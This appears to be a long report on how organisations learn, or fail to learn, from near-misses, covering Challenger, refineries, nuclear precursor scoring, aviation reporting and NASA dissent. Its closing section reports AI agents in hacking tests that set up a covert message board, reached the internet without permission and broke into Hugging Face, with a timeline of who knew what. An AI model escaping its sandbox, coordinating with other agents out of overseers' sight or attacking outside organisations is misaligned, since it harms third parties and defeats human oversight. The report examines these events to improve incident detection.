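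In July 2010, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that injuries and deaths had been falling before the blowout, which he called "a terrible exception to that trend". But injuries and blowouts can have different causes, so a fall in injuries does not necessarily mean that a blowout is less likely. The Chemical Safety Board's *At the time of 2010 gulf blowout Transocean BP industry associations* (2012) found that the offshore industry as a whole measured safety mainly by personal safety and infrequent lagging indicators. Transocean replied that it was gratified that the board had recognised its commitment to personal safety.

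The board also lists other US plants that had serious accidents despite low injury rates. A refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven people in April 2010. A low injury rate therefore doesn't rule out a serious accident. The list is not evidence that injury rates are useless as a warning, though, because the board chose plants that had had accidents.

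### Fifty operations without an accident

Leaders who counted disasters instead of injuries would still learn little from a short period without a disaster, even if they were free of outcome bias.

Suppose a company carries out a hazardous operation that has two barriers. According to the designers, the first fails one time in 1,000 and the second fails one time in 100. An accident happens only if both fail, so if the failures are independent, the designers expect one accident in 100,000 operations. The company completes 50 operations without an accident, but its engineers know that the first barrier failed in ten of them and the second held each time.

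Ten failures in 50 is one in five. If the second barrier does fail one time in 100, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 500 per operation, 200 times the designers' figure.

| | If the designers are right | If the first barrier fails one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in each operation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of 50 operations with no accident | 99.95% | About 90% |
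| Chance that the first barrier fails exactly ten times in 50 | About 1 in 100 billion billion | About 14% |

A director who sees only the 50 good outcomes cannot tell which column is correct, because a clean record is likely under both. If he first thought the two equally plausible, he should now give the designers about a 52% chance of being right. An engineer who knows about the ten failures can rule out the designers' figure for the first barrier. The director may also think the operation is easier than it is, because he does not know about the work that went into the ten recoveries.

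The figure of 1 in 500 depends on two assumptions about the second barrier. The first is that it fails one time in 100. It has held ten times out of ten, but a barrier that failed one time in ten would also do so about 35% of the time. If the second barrier failed that often, the risk of an accident would be 1 in 50.

The other assumption is that whatever breaks the first barrier does not weaken the second. In the shuttle's boosters, the same bending of the metal loosened both O-rings. When two barriers share a weakness, multiplying their failure rates makes the system look safer than it is.

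The calculation also assumes that the company has not repaired the first barrier. If the engineers found and removed the cause after the tenth failure, the old rate no longer applies. They would then need to watch the barrier itself over many more operations to check that the repair worked.

### Twenty-four safe shuttle flights

Before Challenger's last launch, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that estimates risk from such a record by dividing the number of failures plus one by the number of attempts plus two. With no failures in 24 flights, the estimated chance of failure on the next flight is 1 in 26, or about 4%.

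Laplace's rule treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the first flight, which is too pessimistic for a machine that engineers have tested for years. Another approach is to find the failure rates that the record makes implausible. If the true risk had been 12% per flight, there would have been only about a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row, so statisticians call 12% the 95% upper bound. The flights were good evidence that the shuttle did not fail one time in five, but they did little to show whether it was much safer than that.

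NASA's managers thought the space shuttle was much safer than its working engineers did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from the engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

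The 24 successful flights could not show whether the risk of failure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% at the higher risk and 99.98% at the lower. Feynman therefore looked at what had gone wrong on flights that succeeded. He argued that if the risk were as low as managers believed, almost every flight should have been perfect, but NASA had seen repeated problems and near failures.

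Feynman also considered the record of other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

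Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Management again put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, this time for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman calculated the risk from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting problems that NASA knew about and had not solved.

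NASA had also made the engines' record look better by changing the definition of failure. Cracks kept appearing in the blades of a fuel pump. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, to leave a margin before one broke. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but doubted that anyone knew this well enough.

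Feynman had a similar objection to the way officials described the O-rings. Gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Even if the bridge stays up, it has no safety factor left, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. NASA's formula for predicting erosion was also unreliable, since some of the measurements behind it were twice as high as it predicted.

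NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights. That rate is close to the engineers' higher estimates, though NASA redesigned the boosters after the first loss, so the flights were not all alike.

### Temperature and damaged rings

NASA had enough data before Challenger's launch to better estimate the risk from the O-rings. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. They compared heat damage to the O-rings in the joints between booster cases with the joints' temperature at launch.

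Seven flights had such damage, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. A pattern is hard to see in those seven alone, because some were cold and some were warm. Adding the 16 undamaged flights, which all launched at 66°F or above, reveals the pattern. All four flights below that temperature had damage, compared with three of the 19 others. The undamaged flights were informative here only because someone had inspected the rings and recorded the temperature.

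The three statisticians fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of ring damage, then estimated the chance that damage would lead to disaster. By their estimate, the risk of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joint. Waiting until the joint had warmed to 60°F would have reduced the risk to about 2%.

These figures are less certain than they look. No shuttle had launched at anything like 31°F, so the estimate depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. The statistician Michael Lavine criticised this extrapolation in 1991, because other curves could fit the same flights and give different answers at low temperatures. The analysis was also done with hindsight, after a joint had failed on a cold morning, although Thiokol's engineers had identified cold as a danger before the launch. Still, it used only results from before the accident,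 and even a rough version would have challenged the belief that 24 safe flights made the next one safe.

### How nuclear regulators score a near-miss

Nuclear power has the same problem in a more extreme form, because meltdowns are too rare for regulators to judge safety by counting them. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that estimates how close each serious event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor's core. It calculates the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong.

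Analysts begin with a model of all known sequences of failures that could lead to core damage. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed and leave everything else at its normal failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The other generator starts, and nothing worse happens. If that generator fails one time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of 20, analysts score the event at 1 in 1,000.

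When a safeguard is out of order but has not yet been needed, analysts also include the chance that it would have been needed during that period. The commission counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. This definition is narrower than the general meaning of "precursor" because it requires a minimum level of danger.

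In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. The leak had injured nobody, so it would not have affected the plant's injury rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, well above its threshold for a significant precursor.

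The score lets people compare very different events. A manager who only counts near-misses would give the hole at Davis-Besse the same weight as a generator that started a few seconds late. Regulators can also add up a year's scores. Ten events that each score 1 in 1,000 suggest a roughly 1% chance that one of them would have led to core damage, even though no reactor had an accident that year.

The results depend on the quality of the model. If analysts have not thought of a sequence of failures, an event that forms part of it may get a low score or none. Analysts also have to estimate how often people make mistakes under pressure, and they have much less data on this than on failures of pumps and valves. When the programme published its first results in 1982, the industry's safety institute argued that the results greatly exaggerated the risk.

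### Failures that observers do not see

Leaders also learn from the records of other organisations and managers. Jerker Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that these records are misleading because they contain too few failures. Failed firms often close, and people stop studying them. A risky practice may ruin most of the firms that try it and make a few very successful. Someone who studies only the survivors will find the practice among the best performers and conclude that it works.

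The same thing can happen inside one company when it promotes people. Suppose it has 200 plant managers. Half maintain their equipment properly and have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. The other half skimp on maintenance, which gives them a 10% chance. After five years, the company promotes everyone who has met a strict cost target and had no serious accident. Only 20% of the careful managers meet the target, compared with 80% of those who skimp.

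About 95 of the careful managers avoid an accident, and 19 of them also meet the target. Of those who skimped on maintenance, about 59 avoid an accident, and 47 of them also meet the target. The company promotes the 66 managers who did both, 71% of whom had skimped and were lucky. Some of these managers, who now set budgets for other people's plants, may sincerely believe that the maintenance was unnecessary, because they cut it for five years without an accident.

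Denrell's argument needs adjusting for disasters. Investigators write long reports about large accidents, so these do not disappear from view as small firms do. Leaders are more likely to miss the failures that ended quietly, such as a plant that closed after years of breakdowns or a manager who left after an accident too small for the news. They also rarely hear about near-misses at other companies, which have little reason to publish them.

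### When near-miss counts mislead

Near-misses can also mislead leaders. The ten barrier failures in the earlier example were alarming because the designers had expected almost none. If they had expected the first barrier to fail one time in five and had built the second to allow for that, ten failures in 50 operations would have matched their calculations. Leaders therefore can't tell much from a count of near-misses without knowing the number of operations and the failure rate the design assumed.

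Recorded escapes of hazardous material at Texas City increased, and the refinery's equipment was also out of action more often over the same years. Better reporting could in principle explain the increase in escapes, but it would not explain the lost equipment time. Because the two measures depend on different records, they are harder to dismiss together than either would be alone.

Measures of safeguards can become as misleading as injury rates if people's pay depends on them. At Texas City, the consultants found a habit of ticking off safety tasks and then forgetting about the risk. For example, staff had marked an outdated start-up procedure as current. A bonus for completing safety work might have raised the completion rate without improving the work.

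Even so, the oil industry now tracks more than injury rates. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board considers developing and tracking safety performance indicators one of the significant advances since 2005.

### When a clean record is good evidence

A long enough record of good outcomes can show that an operation is safe. By the statistical rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in a large number of attempts, the 95% upper bound on the risk per attempt is three divided by the number of attempts. An airline that has flown three million flights without a fatal accident can be fairly confident that the risk of one is below one in a million per flight.

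By the same rule, the company with two barriers would need about 1,500 operations without an accident to rule out a risk of 1 in 500, and 300,000 to support the designers' claim of 1 in 100,000. Forty years without a major explosion at a single refinery would rule out only an annual risk above about 7%, which is far more than most people would accept at work.

This also explains why BP could trust its injury rate as a measure of injuries. A refinery with thousands of workers has enough falls and cuts each year that a large drop in the rate is unlikely to be chance. BP's mistake was to use the rate to judge the risk of explosions, which were so rare at any one plant that a few years without one revealed little.

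Pooling many sites or flights produces a longer record, but that record is useful only if they face similar risks. A long record from a single site is likewise useful only if its risks stay similar over time. Equipment ages, experienced people leave, and managers find new savings, so safe operations 20 years ago may be weak evidence that the next operation will be safe. Conditions can also change overnight. Challenger's joint was 22 degrees colder at launch than the coldest on any of the 24 earlier flights.

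## Ways of getting near-misses to decision-makers and how well they work

A few years without an accident are little evidence of how safe a hazardous operation is, so an organisation that wants to know sooner has to learn from its near-misses. Some remedies make it safer to report near-misses, some record events automatically, and others let information bypass managers who might block it. Researchers have tested few of these remedies in trials. Most of the evidence comes from organisations that adopted several at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

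### Reporting to someone who cannot punish you

In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to pass the lesson on to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood the controller in the same way and hit the same mountain. All 92 people on board died (NASA, 2021).

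The FAA started a national reporting programme the following May, and in April 1976 it and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot suspend a pilot's licence.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends in a report online or by post, and two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs action, they can alert whoever has the authority to act. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller analysis, which may include phoning the reporter to clear up details. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove any other identifying details, and destroy the original. The finished record goes into a public database.

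The analysts therefore know who the reporter is just long enough to ask questions, which they could not do if reports were anonymous from the start. According to AVweb's *ASRS*, the analysts also delete or blur dates, times and the names of organisations so readers cannot work out who was involved. AVweb counted more than a million reports over 34 years without a breach of confidentiality.

Pilots who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

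- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

Air traffic controllers have a separate programme. The FAA loses little information by excluding accidents, because investigators hear about them anyway. A pilot with a violation in the previous five years gets no protection and so has less reason to report another.

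By the end of 2023, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed a holding pattern running in different directions. In both cases, it was clear who should fix the problem, and the fix was cheap. ASRS has no authority to fix anything itself, so it depends on the people it alerts. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington, for instance, but the helicopter route was not moved before the 2025 collision.

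Alerts have also become rarer relative to reports. NASA's figures work out at roughly one alert for every 190 reports up to 2013 and one for every 600 from 2014 to 2023. Pilots may be reporting more of their own mistakes, which no airport or manufacturer could correct, or the analysts may be struggling to keep up.

It is hard to say how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying became much safer after 1976, but engines, training and cockpit warnings improved as well. The crash of Flight 514 also led the FAA to require equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

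### Why hospitals got less from the same idea

Many hospitals adopted incident reporting with aviation in mind, but their systems usually send reports to the hospital's own managers. Sending them to an independent recipient would help. Immunity might help less than in aviation, because nurses may worry more about their managers and colleagues than about losing their licence.

Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015), in *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety*, argued that hospitals make poor use of near-misses because they are under-reported and not clearly defined. HHS OIG found much the same two problems when it compared hospitals' records with actual harm to patients.

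Even a full set of reports needs someone to interpret it. The emergency physician Robert Wears suggested, in an article described by The Hospitalist (2016), that people in health care often miss the most important points of aviation's safety model when they discuss it. He was writing about *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's book on airline safety investigators. According to a review published by LSE, Macrae describes the rules of thumb these investigators use to interpret brief departures from normal. ASRS likewise employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to read the reports it receives. A hospital that buys reporting software but hires no investigators has adopted only the cheaper part of the system.

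Hospitals also reported only five of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report to outside authorities, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The sample is small, and Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) notes that the hospitals answered the survey in 2023, about patients discharged in 2018. Some records of what the hospitals did may have been hard to find by then.

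HHS OIG recommended that inspectors give priority to an existing rule that makes hospitals accountable for harm to patients. The agency that runs Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation in November 2025 with nothing done. Its recommendation that the agencies responsible agree on common definitions of harm remains open.

Medicine can learn from near-misses. Bennett, in a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, credits the study of incidents with considerable success in airline safety and anaesthesia. In both fields, near-misses are frequent and easy to identify. Bennett expects rarer disasters to be harder to study this way.

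### More danger or more candour

In its first days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. By around 2000 the figure was more than 2,600, according to the Transportation Research Board, and in 2023 it was 8,841. The number grew because more people had heard of the system and could report online, not because flying had become 22 times more dangerous. It also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

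A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against statistical claims that rest only on the number of reports. To interpret a change in that number, managers need a second measure that does not depend on who chooses to report. For example, an airline could use its flight recorders to count the landings that began from an approach that was too fast or too steep.

| | First year | Second year |
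|---|---|---|
| Bad approaches on the recorders | 100 | 60 |
| Bad approaches that pilots reported | 20 | 30 |
| Share reported | 20% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the pilots' reports would think the problem had grown by half, when it had shrunk by 40%. If the airline had set its managers a target of fewer reports, it would now penalise them even though both safety and honesty had improved that year.

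### Recorders that need no volunteers

Airliners record measurements such as speed, height and the position of the controls throughout each flight. In flight-data monitoring, an airline copies the data afterwards and runs software that flags any value outside a set limit. In US programmes, typically only a few trusted people, often including a representative of the pilots' union, can find out which crew was flying and ask them what happened. Other managers see the trends in the data.

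The crew does not have to notice the event, recognise it as a near-miss or admit to it. This matters most where people do not report near-misses, as in the Army unit involved in the Washington collision.

A recorder can show that a plane came in too steeply, but not that a controller was late in clearing it to descend or that the captain was exhausted. Many US programmes therefore give crews an incentive to write an account when the software flags their flight. The software also misses any danger for which nobody has set a limit, and somebody has to judge what it finds, as the FAA's reviewers did with the encounters flagged around Washington.

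The main evidence for flight-data monitoring is how much it detects. Its effect on accidents is harder to isolate because airlines introduced it alongside better training, warning systems and reporting schemes.

### A second chain of command at NASA

After losing Columbia, NASA tried to give engineers a way to reach senior leaders without going through the managers responsible for the schedule. The accident board had recommended an independent authority that would control technical requirements and all exceptions to them, get its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first gave this authority to individual experts known as warrant holders, but later moved it into the ordinary engineering and safety departments.

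*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how technical authority works at NASA's Goddard centre. Project managers decide most matters, but a separate line of engineers runs from each project's lead systems engineer through branch and division heads to NASA's chief engineer and administrator. Safety and medical staff have similar lines. The engineering and safety lines get their funding from outside the project and take their disputes outside it, but at the lowest level the engineer with technical authority still works with the project's managers every day.

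Someone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for senior managers to review can file a formal dissent. The two sides first agree on the points in dispute. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can take the dispute up another level, as far as the administrator. NASA forbids retaliation. The holders of technical authority also have to look for people who may disagree and explain their reasoning to the project manager. This duty might have helped during Columbia's flight, when Linda Ham did not know that the damage assessment team wanted pictures.

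The process still requires the objector to bring a well-supported argument based on data. Rodney Rocha's team could not have shown that Columbia's wing was badly damaged. But under these rules, Rocha could have dissented from the refusal to take pictures, and would only have had to show that the pictures were worth the effort.

NASA also sets a high threshold for formal dissent. An earlier training presentation, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, told staff that a dissenting opinion is "a big deal!" and was not meant for someone who merely preferred another option. This saves senior managers from hearing every quarrel, but many worries about near-misses begin as mild doubts. According to Hyde and colleagues, the most common form of what NASA engineers call "churn" is a dispute that continues after a project has accepted a risk, because people still strongly disagree but nobody has filed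 a dissent.

NASA reviewed the arrangement in 2018 and decided to keep its structure and independent funding but improve the dissent process, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). Starliner's crewed flight six years later was a hard test of the arrangement. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one person who told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed". Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA also initially let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself. NASA did bring the capsule home empty, however. The dissent route may have contributed to that decision, but so may the ground tests and the availability of another spacecraft.

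### Permission to stop the work

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck of a US aircraft carrier had a duty to halt flight operations, under the proper circumstances, without first asking a superior. A sailor who sees a plane about to land on an obstructed deck has no time for a formal dissent. Officers might later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they did not punish a mistaken halt and often praised a correct one in public.

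This rule depends on officers tolerating mistakes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one halt in 50 prevents a crash and each halt lasts ten minutes. The ship then loses a little over eight hours of flying for each crash it avoids. If officers punished the 49 sailors who were wrong, the fiftieth would probably hesitate to call a halt.

The right to stop work helps only people who think that something is wrong. The four men at Los Alamos all saw that the safety pins were missing but went on lifting. Stopping one landing is also easier than stopping a whole deployment. Rochlin and colleagues called the navy a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation was well into the danger zone. On one carrier they followed, the navy had cut two weeks from the training period to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea,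 which visibly increased the risks to people and equipment.

A halt may not inform anyone higher up, either. If the sailor removes a loose tool and flying resumes, the captain may never learn that tools are often left on the deck. Somebody has to record the reason for each halt and look for patterns.

### Leaders who read raw reports

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years, did not want to depend on summaries. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories wrote to him directly and regularly, as did the captains of nuclear ships. In a 1982 lecture, he warned that executives set up information systems to save themselves time and then lose touch with the work.

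The navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. By the rule of three, an annual accident risk above about 0.04% per reactor is implausible, so the record is much stronger evidence than 40 years without an accident at one refinery. But Rickover also controlled the design of the reactors and was unusually strict in choosing and training their operators, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed.

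Few leaders could read every report, and a random sample may miss the serious ones. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 reports, the first level of managers discarded 794, two of them serious. A chief executive who read 20 of the discarded reports at random would have only a 5% chance of finding a serious one. Suppose that a barrier had failed in 50 of the 794 cases, including both serious ones. If the chief executive drew the 20 from those 50, the chance would rise to about 64%. A leader with little time should therefore sample discarded reports that show some sign of danger, such as a failed barrier.

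Senior managers can learn about unreported problems by talking to staff several levels down, and at least one randomised study has tested this approach. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer (2015) examined an 18-month programme at 19 hospitals in which senior managers visited wards, asked staff about problems and worked with them on solutions. On average, the programme made performance worse. Results were better where staff started with problems that were easy to solve and where a senior manager was responsible for making sure someone solved them. If a visit leads to nothing, staff may become more convinced that speaking up is pointless.

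### What aircraft carriers do differently

The rule about halting flights comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s, Rochlin and colleagues studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious failures. On the carriers, units planned the next day's flights largely by arguing and negotiating with each other, and officers rarely had to settle a dispute by giving an order. The researchers had expected carriers to be run by formal orders because their official hierarchy is steep.

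During landings on aircraft carriers, many people listened to the same radio channels and reacted to anything unusual. Each landing plane catches a cable, and crews must set four separate engines to suit its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people might be monitoring the settings. If 12 people each caught only half of the wrong settings, and their lapses were independent, all 12 would miss about one in 4,000. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and no aircraft was recorded as lost because of a wrong setting. Experienced staff estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years.

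Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They advise organisations to stay preoccupied with failure, avoid simplifying, watch how the work is really going, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise.

Preoccupation with failure means treating a small fault as possible evidence of a wider weakness, even if it caused no harm, rather than counting a lucky escape as a success. Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank.

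It is uncertain how far these habits explain the good records. The researchers chose organisations that were doing well, whereas Turner had studied only disasters, so other organisations may have had the same habits and failed. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, concedes that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations that may not have been typical of the whole. A carrier, for example, also has to supply, house and feed 6,000 people. Soule, a practitioner with experience of naval nuclear maintenance, points out in the critique *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the research left out the ships' propulsion plants, and asks whether five principles are the right number.

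### Normal accidents and hidden ones

In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however conscientious its staff. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He also argued that an extra safeguard may make matters worse by adding complexity. If he is right, near-miss reports will always leave gaps, because the next accident may come from a combination of failures that has never occurred before.

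The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to lecture slides from the Brazilian university UNESP, he at first believed that a serious accident was unlikely and that backup systems gave adequate protection, but changed his mind.

In one of his cases, the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, headquarters might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as it would have in an attack.

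Another example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes how an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch when US forces went on higher alert. The base put nuclear warheads on other missiles there, then launched the test missile as planned. The Soviet Union could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

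Sagan found that military organisations sometimes took near-misses as proof that their safeguards worked, and concealed others. In his summary, *Limits of safety*, he writes that parochial interests limited what these organisations learned, and he mentions several previously unknown near-accidents. He also saw a drawback to military discipline, because the loyalty that makes a crew dependable can lead its members to protect one another from outsiders.

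Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin replied that they had never claimed any organisation could rule out accidents. They had described how some did far better than expected. Critics of Perrow add that his theory is hard to disprove, because he can always say that a system with a clean record has not had its accident yet, and because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling.

No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, but this is limited evidence that the safeguards work. If there had been ten close calls, each with a 5% chance of an explosion, there would still have been a 60% chance of none. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) also questions the assumption that nobody has come close to using nuclear weapons since 1945.

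The two theories conflict less than the argument suggests, because good habits can make accidents rarer without preventing them all. Sagan's evidence matters more for near-misses, because it shows that even a highly disciplined organisation can give an unreliable account of its own close calls. This is a reason to send some reports to outsiders, as ASRS does, though secrecy makes that difficult for nuclear weapons.

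### Which near-misses airlines learn from

Airlines have many of the remedies described above, so they are a good place to look for the remedies' effects. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used US data from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with its own record at other times, so lasting differences between airlines, such as their routes, do not distort the result.

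Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Examples of these "benign" events in The Enterprise include the incapacitation of a crew member, faulty cockpit displays, poor handling of a plane as it slowed down after landing, and false alarms.

This matches the experiments in which people became more careful only when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, and suggests that whole companies with professional safety staff react similarly. If one of two pilots collapses and the other lands normally, nobody on board may feel in much danger, but the flight has lost one of its main safeguards. An airline could correct for this by ranking events by how many safeguards were left, as US nuclear regulators do in effect when they score precursors.

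The study is observational, so something else may have caused the improvements. An airline will often do better the year after an unusually bad one, even if it changes nothing. That would not easily explain why airlines improved after accidents at other companies, although new FAA rules might.

Madsen said that the airline industry pays more attention to near-misses than any other industry in the world, according to Newswise. He and his colleagues recommended that airlines report a wider range of events and look for the root causes of departures from normal, even harmless ones. The study's data end in 2007, the year the FAA and the airlines began pooling safety data on a large scale, so it cannot show whether airlines have since become better at learning from events that do not seem dangerous.

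## How warnings travelled inside AI companies

If airlines can fail to learn from a near-miss because it did not look dangerous, AI companies are likely to overlook more of them, because they have no agreed definition of one. Several kinds of event might qualify:

- A model does something outside the limits its developers set, but nobody comes to harm.
- A safeguard fails during a test.
- Staff find a dangerous flaw just before a release.

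Definitions of a near-miss have long differed on whether an event counts when a safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the harm. At an AI company, a flaw that a tester catches the day before release would be a near-miss under some definitions and a barrier that worked under others. Failures during tests are also hard to classify. Developers often run tests to find out where safeguards fail, so a failure may only mean that the test worked as intended. It looks more like a near-miss if the model also does something the test was not supposed to allow.

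In May 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents, systems that can work on a task by themselves for a long time. One agent's task was impossible because it required files from the internet, which the agent couldn't access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent tried to get online anyway and failed, but the attempt left a file on a service that other agents also used. Within a week, agents were using the service to leave one another notes.

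The first attempt was not a near-miss by a strict definition, because the barrier held. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should treat any such attempt as "a very general failure" even if it had no chance of success. Feynman applied similar reasoning to burnt O-rings on shuttles that landed safely.

Without a shared definition, people count different things. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, refers to more than 100 cases of agents leaving their test environments and attacking outside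 organisations. Calculating a rate from these counts would also require the number of tests the companies had run.

### Who knew what at OpenAI

OpenAI tests how good its models are at hacking, partly to decide what safeguards they need. It runs these tests in isolated computer environments called sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. In the summer of 2026, agents in the tests exchanged messages without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

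OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, makes it possible to follow what different people in the company knew.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were using an improvised message board and had reached the internet. | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. | Responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
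| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests. | The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in without naming a culprit. | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
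| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. | Responders saw no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI compared stolen login details with Hugging Face. | OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack, citing a talk the company gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

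By the end of June, people at OpenAI had noticed the message board at least twice. But in early July, its existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", so they treated the July break-in mainly as a software fault. They closed the known routes into the shared service, and the tests restarted two days later.

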